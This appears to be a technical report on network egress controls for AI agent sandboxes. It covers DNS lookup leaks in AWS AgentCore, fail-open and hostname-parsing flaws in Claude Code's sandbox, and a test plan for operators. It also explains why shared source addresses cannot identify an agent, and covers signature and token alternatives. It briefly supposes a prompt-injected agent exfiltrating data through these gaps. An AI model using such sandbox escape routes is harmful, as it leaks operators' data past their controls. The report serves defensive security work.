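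AWS had left DNS lookups on so that the interpreter could find S3. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered the gap separately. It found that the virtual machine held an address for uploading logs to S3, which suggested that the machine could look up S3's name. The machine could also look up every other name, although S3 needs only a few Amazon names.

How much an attacker could steal depended on the interpreter's permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account. Unit 42 says customers often gave sandboxed interpreters powerful roles because they trusted the isolation.

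### Seven months from report to fix

BeyondTrust and Unit 42 give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the gap to AWS |
| 4 September 2025 | AWS reproduces it |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS says that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports the same gap |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
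| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the route |

In a statement published by BeyondTrust, AWS said the service was "operating as expected" because S3 access needed DNS, and recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. But AWS had also scored the finding's severity at 7.5 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with calling the behaviour intended. The corrected documentation helped new customers choose a mode, but customers who had relied on the old description still had an open route.

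AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access to AWS services". *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) supports this with an independent test of the modes in one AWS account on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, lookups for Google and GitHub failed. Four AWS service names resolved, but only S3 accepted a connection.

S3 is still a shared host. Gebala suggests that a manipulated agent might be able to copy data to a stranger's bucket if the agent's role allows it, but did not test this. Gebala recommends narrowing the role, but that would not help if the agent used a key the stranger supplied.

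### VPC mode and its own lookup gap

In VPC mode, the interpreter has no internet access by default. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, the customer chooses the network segments and firewall rules, and reaches AWS services through private endpoints. A policy on the S3 endpoint can name the permitted buckets, which addresses the shared-host problem more directly than a narrower role does.

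VPC mode alone does not stop DNS lookups. Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, but the interpreter could still look up google.com through AWS's default DNS service. Gebala then attached Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS product that filters lookups, and allowed only Amazon's names. After that, the google.com lookup failed and the Amazon lookups still worked. Gebala did not try to send data through DNS lookups, so the test did not confirm an actual leak.

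A customer who followed AWS's advice and moved from Sandbox to VPC mode could therefore have kept the same gap. AWS told Unit 42 that customers could add the DNS firewall, but its automated compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, only flags interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode. An interpreter in VPC mode passes whether or not its DNS lookups are filtered.

AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes a default-deny firewall inside the private network for agents that need access to a few websites. The firewall reads the site's name from the TLS handshake and drops the connection if the name is not on an allowlist. AWS warns that a program could give a false name in the handshake, and recommends filtering DNS lookups as well.

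An egress policy should therefore cover DNS as well as ordinary connections. If a sandbox needs one service, its resolver should answer only for the names that service uses.

### An empty allowlist that allowed everything

Claude Code's local sandbox is built on sandbox-runtime, an open-source library from Anthropic. Until November 2025, an empty list of allowed domains removed all of the library's network restrictions, although according to its documentation it should have blocked all network access.

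The code checked whether the list contained any domains to decide both whether to start the filtering proxy and whether to restrict the network at all. When the list was empty, the code didn't start the proxy, which made sense because the proxy would have had nothing to permit, but it also left the network unrestricted.

| Allowed domains | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No network settings | No restriction | No restriction |
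| Empty list | No restriction | Everything blocked |
| One domain | Only that domain | Only that domain |

Anthropic fixed this by separating the decision to restrict network access from the decision to start the proxy. Any network configuration now turns on the restriction, but the proxy starts only if the list contains a domain.

The fix reached the library in version 0.0.16 on 24 November and Claude Code in version 2.0.55 two days later. GitHub's advisory, *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), followed on 4 December and rates the severity as low. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under its number in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and its entry, *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), gives a score of 1.8 out of 10. That seems too low for the people affected, since anyone who deliberately entered an empty list to get the strictest setting got the loosest one.

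The advisory covers the library but not Claude Code. Aonan Guan, a security researcher at Wyze Labs who had also reported the flaw, asked for a separate CVE entry for Claude Code. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined because the root cause was in the library. That is a reasonable way to catalogue a bug, but many Claude Code users don't know that the library exists. Those who had relied on an empty list got no notice to check for leaks or replace their keys.

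A simple test would have caught the error by setting an empty list of allowed domains and then trying to reach any outside site from the sandbox. Trying a forbidden site with one domain on the list would have missed it, because the proxy was then running and blocked the request.

### Other settings that fail open

An empty allowed list is ambiguous because some products deliberately treat it as permissive. *Proxy domains*, from the documentation of the sandbox provider Blaxel, specifies that an empty allowed list permits every domain that is not forbidden. Everruns also normally treats an empty list as no restriction. An operator who copies settings from one product to another could therefore allow every domain when they meant to allow none. Separate names for the two choices, such as None and Full in Claude Code's cloud environments, avoid the confusion.

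A control can also fail open when a component is missing. Claude Code's sandbox does this unless the operator sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. On Linux, the sandbox can also start without an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Without the filter, a sandboxed program could connect to one outside the sandbox, which may have the network access that the sandbox lacks. The packages for version 2.1.92 again included the helper for this filter, "restoring" the block, according to Anthropic's release notes dated 4 April 2026.

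Misread settings can have the same effect. In early April, Anthropic fixed a bug in which a permission rule with certain names made Claude Code silently ignore the whole settings file. AWS's firewall, by default, filters domains only for traffic from its own private network. AWS warns that if several networks share the firewall, traffic from the others bypasses the domain rules until the operator adds their address ranges.

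Failing closed means that a fault stops work. Claude Code 2.1.92 added a policy setting that makes the program exit if it cannot fetch the administrator's current settings. With this on, developers cannot start Claude Code during an outage of the settings service. This interruption is probably worth accepting on machines that hold valuable keys, but less so on machines with nothing private to leak.

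### One host name, read in two ways

The other Claude Code flaw affected allowlists with wildcards such as `*.example.com`. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the proxy checked whether the requested name had an allowed ending, but the operating system stopped reading before the end of the name. The proxy could therefore approve a name while the system connected to a different host.

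Let r be the host name as the program sends it. If the filter reads it as host f(r), and the system connects to host g(r), the rule is reliable only when

f(r) = g(r) for every request r that the filter accepts.

A proxy must connect to the same hostname it checked. It can ensure this by parsing the hostname once, rejecting anything malformed, checking the parsed result and using that exact result to open the connection. Blaxel's proxy does something similar with web paths, converting them to a standard form before comparing them with its rules.

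Codex and AWS's firewall have weaknesses for the same reason. Codex may approve one IP address and connect to another if the DNS answer changes in between. AWS's firewall checks the name in the TLS handshake, but the program separately chooses the address its packets go to.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own security team had found the flaw. The company published the fix in the library's repository on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Guan gives the first safe version as 2.1.90, released on 1 April according to Anthropic's release notes. By either account, the flaw had been present for more than five months, since the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025.

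Guan accepts Anthropic's timeline but objects that there was no advisory, CVE entry or release note. He told Lyons that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, because its users believe they have a boundary. This overstates the case, since a flawed sandbox still stops many accidental connections, but false confidence does change what people put inside a sandbox, as Unit 42 observed with the powerful roles in AgentCore. By 3 December 2026, Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed version 2.1.335, so current installations are well past both fixes.

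### A test plan for operators

An operator can check a sandbox using two web servers and a domain whose DNS server they control. The sandbox should have the same settings as in real use, but contain only harmless test data.

| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result | What another result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Request a page from the allowed server | The page arrives | The network is down or the rule is wrong, so failures in the other tests prove little |
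| Request a page from the other server | The request fails and the server logs no request | Default deny is off, or another allow layer permits the host |
| Empty the allowlist and request both pages | Both requests fail | The product treats an empty list as no restriction |
| Look up a new name in the operator's domain | The lookup fails and the DNS server logs nothing | Data can leave through lookups |
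| Connect to the second server by its IP address | The connection fails | The filter checks only names |
| Repeat the tests from a script that another program starts | The results are the same | The rules do not cover child processes |

In a test of a deny rule, the logs at the receiving end matter as much as the result inside the sandbox. In BeyondTrust's first test, the command appeared to fail, but the lookup had already reached the researchers' server.

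A test of AWS's firewall has to attempt a full HTTPS request. The firewall lets the initial TCP connection complete so it can read the site's name, so a test that only opens a connection would falsely report a leak. AWS also notes that rule changes take a few minutes to apply, and that a 403 error from an allowed site usually comes from the site's own bot detection.

The lookup test should cover other DNS servers as well as the default one. AWS's DNS firewall does not inspect lookups sent directly to another DNS provider, though AWS says its network firewall can filter them. Novita, another sandbox provider, automatically permits Google's public DNS server whenever the rules contain a domain, so its sandboxes may fail this test by design.

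Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside its sandbox, so they need separate tests. Anthropic suggests trying to create a file in the home directory to confirm that the sandbox is on. This is a useful first check, but it tests only file access, so it would probably have missed the empty-list flaw.

Operators should repeat the tests after every update or settings change, since a vendor can withdraw a fix, as AWS did in November 2025. The plan would have caught AgentCore's open lookups and Claude Code's empty-list error, but not the wildcard flaw, because the proxy handled ordinary host names correctly. Finding that kind of error requires testing with deliberately malformed names, which belongs in the vendor's test suite. Operators can reduce their exposure by listing exact hosts instead of wildcards and installing updates promptly.

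## What a shared source address proves about an agent

The service that receives an agent's request may also block it. Many companies accept connections to their services only from addresses on a list, called a source-address allowlist. If every address on the list belongs to the company's own offices, a match is good evidence that the caller is inside the company. But an agent in an AI provider's cloud usually calls from the provider's addresses, which other customers' agents also use.

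### Why companies check source addresses

A source address is harder for an attacker to use than an access key, which works for anyone who has a copy. Before a web server accepts a request over TLS, it exchanges several messages with the caller, sending its replies to the source address on the caller's packets. An attacker who puts a false address on those packets doesn't receive the replies, so the connection never opens.

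Companies therefore use addresses to limit where a stolen key works. GitHub (2019) gave this reason for introducing source-address allowlists for organisations on its Enterprise Cloud plan. A company could list the addresses of its offices and its staff proxy, and GitHub would refuse an employee's access token from any other address.

In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an AI chatbot for marketing, and used them to break into the business applications of more than 700 organisations. According to *The Salesloft incident* (2025) by Okta, a login software company and Drift customer, the attackers also tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account, but failed because they connected from an unauthorised address. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that Drift had published the addresses it called from, which lets customers accept Drift's tokens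 only from those addresses.

Okta sells related controls, so it has a commercial interest in this story. Still, the rule worked as GitHub had described. The attackers had a real token but apparently couldn't use it from an address on the list.

### Four providers' address policies

Anthropic publishes the addresses from which its products send requests, and the list has grown quickly. In September 2025, it listed five individual addresses. By June 2026, the Korean edition of its *IP addresses* page, *IP 주소*, listed the block 160.79.104.0/21 instead. By November, the English edition had added 153.61.208.0/20. The two blocks contain 2,048 and 4,096 addresses, or 6,144 in all.

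A company that copied the list in June and never checked it again would refuse calls from two thirds of these addresses. Anthropic also tells customers to delete the five old addresses, which is sensible because another company may later use them.

The page has a separate list of the addresses that receive traffic, and it includes only the first quarter of 160.79.104.0/21. *Pitfall* used the whole block as a destination rule, so the rule was probably copied from a list of source addresses.

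Anthropic's customers share its outbound addresses. Anthropic tells Claude Tag administrators that it offers no dedicated addresses for individual organisations, and that an allowlist entry for the range "admits Anthropic's infrastructure as a whole". The range also carries more than sandbox traffic. Anthropic says that web searches, page fetches and calls to MCP servers leave from the same addresses on the AWS version of its developer platform. A company that checked only the address might therefore show an internal page to any user who asked Claude to fetch it.

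OpenAI publishes one list for ChatGPT's connections to outside services and another for Codex cloud, so a company can allow traffic from one without allowing the other. But OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* says that a matching address identifies OpenAI's network, "not a specific user or workspace". The lists change, and OpenAI advises customers to download them regularly and update their rules automatically.

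Automatic updates don't help when the published list is incomplete. *[bug] unpublished IP addresses* (msandersfresha, 2026) reports connections to a chat app from seven addresses missing from OpenAI's ChatGPT list of 24 June. Another user in the thread listed eleven blocks totalling 192 addresses and asked whether they were genuine. The requests carried OpenAI's usual client name, but any program can send that name.

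OpenAI's list of 8 July covered all the blocks. Until then, a company that enforced the published list would have refused genuine ChatGPT traffic. In a later reply, someone who was apparently an OpenAI employee called the ranges "best effort" and strongly recommended checking ChatGPT's certificate instead.

Cursor publishes the addresses of its cloud agents too, but changes them occasionally and does not recommend them "as your primary security mechanism". It also offers a proxy for git traffic with three fixed addresses. In *Cursor is unable to connect to my Github*, Venkatesh reports the problem this proxy is meant to solve. GitHub was refusing the agent's connections because the agent's address changed, and an access token did not help because GitHub checked the address first.

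Cursor gave Venkatesh the same three addresses that appear in its public documentation. These addresses don't distinguish one customer's agents from another's.

Cursor does not publish the addresses from which its servers send requests to a customer's own model endpoint. A reply in another forum thread, *Can we get Cursor Server egress IP ranges*, explains that this pool of addresses is not stable and recommends authenticating the requests.

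E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, offers no fixed source addresses on any plan. Its sandboxes in Google's cloud connect from Google's addresses, and a customer can allow the ranges for the regions where the sandboxes run. E2B calls this a coarse allowlist, because all of Google Cloud's customers share those ranges. For sandboxes on AWS, E2B tells customers to route traffic through their own proxy.

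The policies leave a company with these choices if it wants to admit its own agents by the provider's addresses:

| Agent traffic | Narrowest published list | Who else the rule admits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag | Two blocks with 6,144 addresses | Anthropic's other customers and products |
| ChatGPT or Codex cloud | The list for that product | Other users of the product |
| Cursor, git only | Three addresses | Other customers who use the git proxy |
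| Cursor, other cloud-agent traffic | A list that changes | Other customers' cloud agents |
| E2B on Google Cloud | Google's ranges for the region | Any Google Cloud customer there |

### What an address does to the odds

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the limits of a shared address precise. Suppose a company's agent calls the company's reporting service through an AI provider. Let M mean that a request comes from the company's own agent, S that it comes from a stranger's agent at the same provider, and R that its source address is in the provider's range. The odds between the two agents, once the service has seen the address, are

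P(M | R) / P(S | R) = [P(R | M) / P(R | S)] × [P(M) / P(S)].

The first factor on the right compares how likely each agent is to call from the range. If both always do, this factor is 1, so seeing the address doesn't change the odds.

Now assume that the service receives 1,000 requests and admits only the provider's range:

| Who sent the request | Requests received | Requests admitted |
|---|---|---|
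| The company's own agent | 600 | 600 |
| Strangers' agents at the same provider | 150 | 150 |
| Callers elsewhere on the internet | 250 | 0 |

The check lets through all 600 requests from the company's agent and all 150 from strangers' agents, so the odds that a request comes from the company's agent rather than a stranger's stay at 4 to 1. The company's share of the requests rises from 60% to 80% only because the check excludes the 250 requests from outside the range.

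Knowing the exact address doesn't necessarily help. If a provider assigns each agent one of 6,144 addresses at random, every agent has the same 1 in 6,144 chance of using a particular address, so seeing that address doesn't change the odds. The odds change only if the provider sends some customers' traffic from certain addresses more often. For example, if the company's agent were three times as likely as a stranger's to use an address, seeing that address would raise the odds from 4:1 to 12:1. But the company would have to know about this pattern, and the provider could change it at any time. An address dedicated to one customer avoids the problem because strangers' agents don't use it.

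Even then, the address doesn't show why the agent made the request. An agent following a hidden instruction in a support ticket sends requests from the same address as one doing its assigned task.

Address sharing is also common outside AI. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) searched a week of request logs from July 2025, taken from a large content delivery network, for addresses shared by many users. The combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly each day, whereas one household's traffic varies irregularly from hour to hour.

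Hsu and colleagues counted an address as massively shared if the strongest cycle in its traffic lasted 24 hours and three smooth waves could reproduce most of the traffic pattern. In a test using home connections from one American internet provider, the combined traffic of about 75 subscribers consistently met the standard for smoothness. Less than 2% of active addresses were massively shared, but they produced more than 40% of all traffic. Cloud networks accounted for 14% of the massively shared traffic, largely because of proxy services.

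The method may miss many agents. It relies on a daily pattern of human activity, so it could miss an address used for automated jobs around the clock, even if many customers share it.

Sharing also makes it harder to block abuse. If a stranger's agent floods the reporting service, the company can't block the shared address without risking its own agent's access, just as blocking a shared destination address can cut off unrelated websites. A proposal published in May 2026 would let network operators report which of their addresses are shared, but Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear how widely operators will adopt it.

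### When a thief can call from the same range

Suppose an attacker copies the key that the company's agent uses for the reporting service. What else the attacker needs depends on which addresses the service admits:

| Addresses the service admits | What a thief needs besides the key |
|---|---|
| Only the company's own network | A way into that network |
| The AI provider's shared range | A way to send requests through the provider's products |
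| Any address | Nothing |

Breaking into a company's network can be difficult, but a thief can buy access to an AI provider's products. A stolen key that works only from a popular provider's range can therefore be almost as useful to a thief as one that works from anywhere. The address rule protects the key less as more products send traffic from that range and as their users get more freedom to choose what to send.

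The attackers in the Drift theft would have passed Okta's address check if they could have sent requests from an allowed address. A marketing chatbot probably gives its customers few ways to send requests from such an address. But coding agents run commands for their users, who often choose which hosts those commands can reach.

The company's egress settings don't protect it from a stranger's agent that already has a copy of the key. A connector's list of allowed websites only stops the company's own Claude from sending the key to the wrong host.

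Suppose thieves try the copied key 100 times, 95 times from rented servers elsewhere and five times through the AI provider. The address rule stops the 95 attempts from elsewhere. If the thieves learn about the rule and send all their requests through the provider, it stops none. How well the rule works depends on the attackers' knowledge and effort, which the company cannot control.

Going through an AI provider also has disadvantages for a thief. The provider can probably trace the requests to an account and close it, and the model may refuse to help. Some routes, such as Anthropic's GitHub proxy, also limit what a request can reach. But the company that owns the reporting service sees only an address shared by many customers, so it needs the provider's help to find the account.

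### The Azure service tags dispute

In 2024, Microsoft and the security company Tenable disagreed about a similar problem in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure customers can use a service tag, a name that stands for the addresses of an Azure service, in their firewall rules instead of maintaining a list of those addresses themselves.

Azure Monitor Availability Tests, for example, sends requests to a customer's website to check that it is working. A customer whose website is behind a firewall can let the tests through by allowing the tag ApplicationInsightsAvailability. But all customers' tests come from the same public addresses, and each customer chooses where to send theirs. Another customer's test could therefore pass the firewall too, and the website might process the request if it had no login check of its own.

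Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Firewall Bypass Vulnerability* (2024) lists 11 affected services, including Azure DevOps and Azure Machine Learning. Tenable rated the severity as high. According to Microsoft's *Improved guidance for Azure network service tags* (2024), the harm depends partly on whether the target checks who is calling, how much of the request the attacker controls, and whether the attacker can see the response.

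Microsoft and Tenable agreed on the behaviour but disagreed on how to classify it. Microsoft confirmed a vulnerability on 31 January and paid Tenable a bounty. After further investigation, it told Tenable in May that the issue was not a firewall bypass, and concluded that service tags worked as designed and were not a security boundary. Microsoft changed the documentation instead of the behaviour, as AWS later did with AgentCore's DNS lookups. It found no evidence that anyone had abused the tags.

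Tenable published its advisory on 3 June with "Firewall Bypass" still in the title, and warned that customers had to act because the behaviour remained. Microsoft strongly recommended that customers review their rules, but did not describe any action as mandatory or put an extra notice in the Azure portal.

Microsoft is right that the firewall followed the rule, which admits a set of addresses. But a customer who enters the name of a testing service in a firewall rule can easily believe that it admits only their own tests. Better documentation helps people who read it, but it doesn't protect a site that still relies on an old rule with no login check behind it. For the availability tests, Microsoft recommends adding a secret token to each request and having the website reject requests without it.

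An entry for an AI provider's range has the same weakness, and an agent may give its user more control over the request than an availability test does. Anthropic and OpenAI state this limitation on the pages that list the addresses, which makes the misunderstanding less likely.

### The GitHub outage of May 2026

Address rules can also block the agents they are supposed to admit. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic reported that an infrastructure change had altered the addresses it used to connect to GitHub. Organisations that restricted GitHub access by source address could no longer rely on Claude Code's remote sessions, plugin syncing from GitHub Enterprise, or Claude Security, even though they hadn't changed their rules.

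Pingoru's *Connection failures for organizations restricting GitHub access by IP address* (2026) reproduces the updates from Anthropic's status page:

| Time (UTC) | Update |
|---|---|
| 6 May, 22:32 | Anthropic has identified the cause and is restoring the old addresses |
| 7 May, 15:17 | A fix is in place and Anthropic is monitoring it |
| 7 May, 16:36 | Anthropic marks the incident as resolved |

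The incident lasted about 18 hours by these times, but individual customers may have had shorter or longer outages. Anthropic had already found the cause when it posted the first update, so some failures probably began before then. The fix was in place more than an hour before Anthropic closed the incident.

Anthropic told customers that they would not need to change their allowlists. Restoring the old addresses was probably faster than asking every affected organisation to add new ones. Anthropic warns in its setup instructions for Claude Tag that allowlist changes can take days to come into effect on enterprise systems.

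Instead of copying addresses by hand, a GitHub organisation can inherit the address list of a GitHub App (an integration it has installed). Anthropic recommends this to Enterprise Cloud customers who use Claude Code on the web. Inheritance can prevent an outage only if Anthropic adds new addresses to the app's list before it starts using them. Anthropic promises not to change its published addresses without notice, but it can't give notice of an accidental change.

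Some address rules don't admit an agent even when they list the right addresses. Google's VPC Service Controls put a boundary around a customer's cloud data, and an exception based on source addresses does not let in Claude Tag's queries to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An administrator has to allow those queries another way.

### Keeping address rules as an outer filter

Despite these problems, a source-address allowlist is useful if the service also checks a credential. Let R be the set of requests from the provider's range and K the set of requests with a valid key. The service should accept only

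R ∩ K,

the requests that meet both conditions. A stranger's agent in the range then fails without a key, and a thief with a key fails from outside the range. An attacker has to have both.

A service is at risk when it accepts an address in place of a key. The exposed Azure systems accepted every request that came from an allowed address. A company can make a similar mistake if it lets callers from "trusted" addresses skip the login and asks only other callers for a key. If the trusted addresses include those an AI provider's customers share, every one of those customers can get in without a key.

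Anthropic's 6,144 addresses are about one in 700,000 possible IPv4 addresses. A rule that admits only requests from these addresses stops most automated scanning and any thief who tries a stolen key from an ordinary server. The protection is weaker than this fraction suggests, because attackers can choose where they connect from.

Address rules can also help a company notice that a key has been stolen. Okta argues that unusual access is much easier to detect when a machine normally connects from a stable set of addresses. If a valid key is used from a different address, either the provider has changed its addresses or someone has copied the key, and the company should investigate both possibilities. Okta found the failed attempts to use its Drift token when it searched its logs after learning of the theft, but an automatic alert could have revealed them sooner.

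Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* says that Enterprise customers can have Anthropic check the source address of every authenticated request, and calls the feature "an additional layer of security". According to Anthropic, the check doesn't cover messages that people send to Claude Tag in Slack.

How useful an outer filter is depends on the provider. Anthropic's published blocks and Cursor's three git addresses are narrow enough to exclude most outsiders and easy to check for changes. Blocking every address missing from OpenAI's lists risks another failure like the one in mid-2026. A company that verifies ChatGPT's certificate could instead allow requests from unlisted addresses and raise an alert. The filter adds little protection for E2B's sandboxes on Google Cloud, because a thief can rent a server in the same region.

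## Ways to identify an agent without relying on its address

A shared source address identifies only the provider. The receiving service may also need to identify which of the provider's products is calling, which customer the agent works for, which user gave it the task, and which session it is running in. Each further detail lets the service refuse more of the callers that share the address.

### Address pools for one kind of traffic

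Some providers send different kinds of traffic from different addresses. Qoder, a coding tool with cloud agents, uses one fixed pool of addresses for calls to MCP servers and for webhooks (messages its platform sends automatically when something happens). According to Qoder's *Outbound IP Addresses (MCP and Webhooks)*, commands in the sandbox connect to the internet from another pool. A company can therefore accept MCP calls to its server and block requests that strangers' agents send from a shell. But Qoder does not promise each customer its own addresses, so a stranger could presumably set up a connector to the same server and call it from the accepted pool.

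Cursor's git proxy similarly separates git traffic from agents' other traffic, and it works with any git host, including GitLab and Bitbucket. If a git server admits only the proxy's addresses, it blocks the agents' downloads and API calls but still admits git traffic from other Cursor customers.

### A certificate for ChatGPT

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. OpenAI recommends this method for ChatGPT plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside services through MCP servers. OpenAI's *Authentication* tells the server's operator to check that:

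- the client has presented a certificate that OpenAI's certificate authority for connectors issued;
- the certificate is valid for identifying a client;
- the name in it is `mtls.prod.connectors.openai.com`.

OpenAI advises against accepting only one particular certificate, because it may replace the certificate at any time.

These checks work from any address, so they would have admitted genuine ChatGPT traffic in mid-2026, when OpenAI's published address list was incomplete. They also keep out other programs that send from OpenAI's addresses without the private key. However, ChatGPT presents the same identity for all of its users, so a stranger's ChatGPT passes too. A company cannot solve this by giving ChatGPT a certificate or API key of its own, because ChatGPT does not support either.

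### Signed web requests

An agent that browses the web visits many sites whose owners have never dealt with its provider. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for identifying such agents without any prior arrangement. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard from February 2024 for signing parts of a web request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the process:

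1. The provider publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs parts of its request with the matching private key. It adds the signature, a list of the signed parts, and the address of the public keys.
3. The site fetches the keys from that address, or uses a copy it has saved.
4. If one of the keys verifies the signature, the site can attribute the request to that address.

The site has to record which address each key came from. If it stores all keys in one list and looks them up only by identifier, it could verify a request with a stranger's key and still attribute it to ChatGPT because the request included ChatGPT's key address. OpenAI could not prevent this by changing its own keys, since the site would not have used them to verify the request.

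A signature also protects only the parts of a request that it covers, which must include at least the site's host name or the full web address. If it covers only the host name, anyone who sees the request can reuse the signature for other pages, methods and content on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. A ChatGPT request that Willison examined in August 2025 was better protected because its signature also covered the method and path and expired after one hour.

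Web Bot Auth is not yet an internet standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) intends its draft by Meunier and Major, dated 1 September 2026, to become one, but the details may still change.

Several providers already use the proposal. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify the signatures automatically for sites that use their services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* announced signing for AgentCore's browser in October 2025. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* still describes the feature as a preview that customers have to turn on.

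Google added instructions for website owners on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only some Google-Agent requests and advises sites to keep checking addresses as well. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change, Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

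Because adoption is so uneven, a missing signature is weak evidence that a request is fake. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat a signature that fails the check differently from one they cannot check, for example because the keys are unavailable.

A site can use a valid signature to recognise OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, but not to identify the customer whose task it is doing. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the platform signs such agents' requests while users direct the work.

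### Addresses and tunnels for one customer

Cloudflare sells dedicated egress addresses, which no other customer of its gateway uses. If a company routes its agents' traffic through that gateway, an outside service can allow the company's addresses and block all others. This requires the company to control the route. It could do that for agents on its own machines, but Claude Tag's traffic leaves from Anthropic's shared range.

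*Manage and control the use of dedicated egress IPs* (Aggarwal and Chang) describes rules that choose the outgoing address by user, destination or location. One customer, a large credit processor, needed a fixed address for an outside service that assessed the risk of transactions. The rules let it use the dedicated address for that service alone and send everything else from Cloudflare's shared pool. A company could use similar rules to give its agents a different address from its staff, because otherwise an outside service cannot tell an agent from an employee's browser.

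Cloudflare also sells Aegis, a product that reserves addresses for one customer's traffic from Cloudflare's network to that customer's own server (Cloudflare, 2025). Many servers behind Cloudflare accept connections only from its published ranges, but other customers' traffic comes from those ranges too. A request from a reserved address, by contrast, has passed through that customer's Cloudflare configuration, though the address does not identify who made the request. Cloudflare presents Aegis as an intermediate solution for customers whose hardware or systems cannot use mutual TLS or a tunnel.

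A private tunnel removes the need for a public server. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes one for MCP servers inside a company's network. The company runs a small program there that connects out to OpenAI, fetches waiting requests, passes them to the MCP server and returns the answers over its outbound connection. Strangers cannot connect to the MCP server from the internet, whatever address or key they have, because the company's firewall does not have to accept incoming connections.

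The company chooses which OpenAI organisations and ChatGPT workspaces can use the tunnel, so it also separates customers. For ordinary web services, the program can limit the agent to a fixed list of destinations and methods. If the program stops, requests fail until it reconnects. OpenAI does not support tunnels for public plugins, which need a publicly reachable server.

Cursor supports private access through third-party products such as Tailscale and Cloudflare Tunnel. With Cloudflare Tunnel, a company can require an access token at the tunnel's hostname and store the token as a secret for the agent.

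Every request through OpenAI's tunnel reaches the MCP server from the program on the local network, so the server still needs to check the user.

### OAuth and the user behind the request

OAuth 2.1 lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. OpenAI recommends it alongside mutual TLS, so that the certificate identifies ChatGPT and an access token identifies the user. The token comes from an authorisation server, which the company can run itself or rent:

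1. ChatGPT asks the MCP server which authorisation server it uses.
2. ChatGPT sends the user there to log in and approve certain permissions, such as reading files.
3. The authorisation server returns a code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an access token. An extra check stops anyone who intercepts the code from using it.
4. ChatGPT attaches the token to each request, and the MCP server checks who issued it, which server it is for, when it expires and what it permits.

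A stranger's ChatGPT can present the right certificate, but the stranger cannot get a token without a company account. The company can also limit each employee's token to the access that employee should have.

The method depends on a person logging in. ChatGPT does not support machine-to-machine login through OAuth, so it cannot act as the company itself. The token also does not show which conversation led to the request.

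OAuth does not help a public website without user accounts stop one abusive user. According to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), the difficulty is that servers can identify the intermediary but not the user behind it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on one account behind a shared agent. A site could then block that account without blocking the agent's other users. A new coalition plans to take the wider problem of agent identity to the IETF, but it has not named its members.

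### Cursor's tokens for a single session

Cursor's cloud agents can identify a single session. They use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a login standard built on OAuth. Cursor's *OIDC tokens* explains how the agent gets and uses a token:

1. The agent asks for a token through a local socket on its virtual machine, and names the service that will receive it.
2. Cursor fills in statements about the session, called claims, and signs them with its private key.
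3. The agent sends the token to the service.
4. The service checks the signature with Cursor's public keys and decides from the claims whether to allow the request.

The token expires after five minutes, and the agent then has to request another. These claims are the most useful for access rules:

| Claim | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, `https://api.cursor.com` |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the service the token is for |
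| `sub` | The agent's owner, unless the agent asks for another value such as the team |
| `team_id` | The team that owns the agent |
| `cloud_agent_id` | The individual cloud agent |
| `repo_urls` | All the repositories in the session, if Cursor knows the complete set |
| `nbf` and `exp` | The times between which the token is valid |

The agent chooses the audience, but Cursor fills in the team and owner claims from its own records, so a stranger's agent cannot identify itself as part of the company's team.

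Suppose a company's team has the number 123, and its reporting service is at `https://reports.example`. With t as the current time, the service accepts a request only if Cursor's signature is valid and

iss = `https://api.cursor.com` ∧ aud = `https://reports.example` ∧ nbf ≤ t < exp ∧ team_id = 123.

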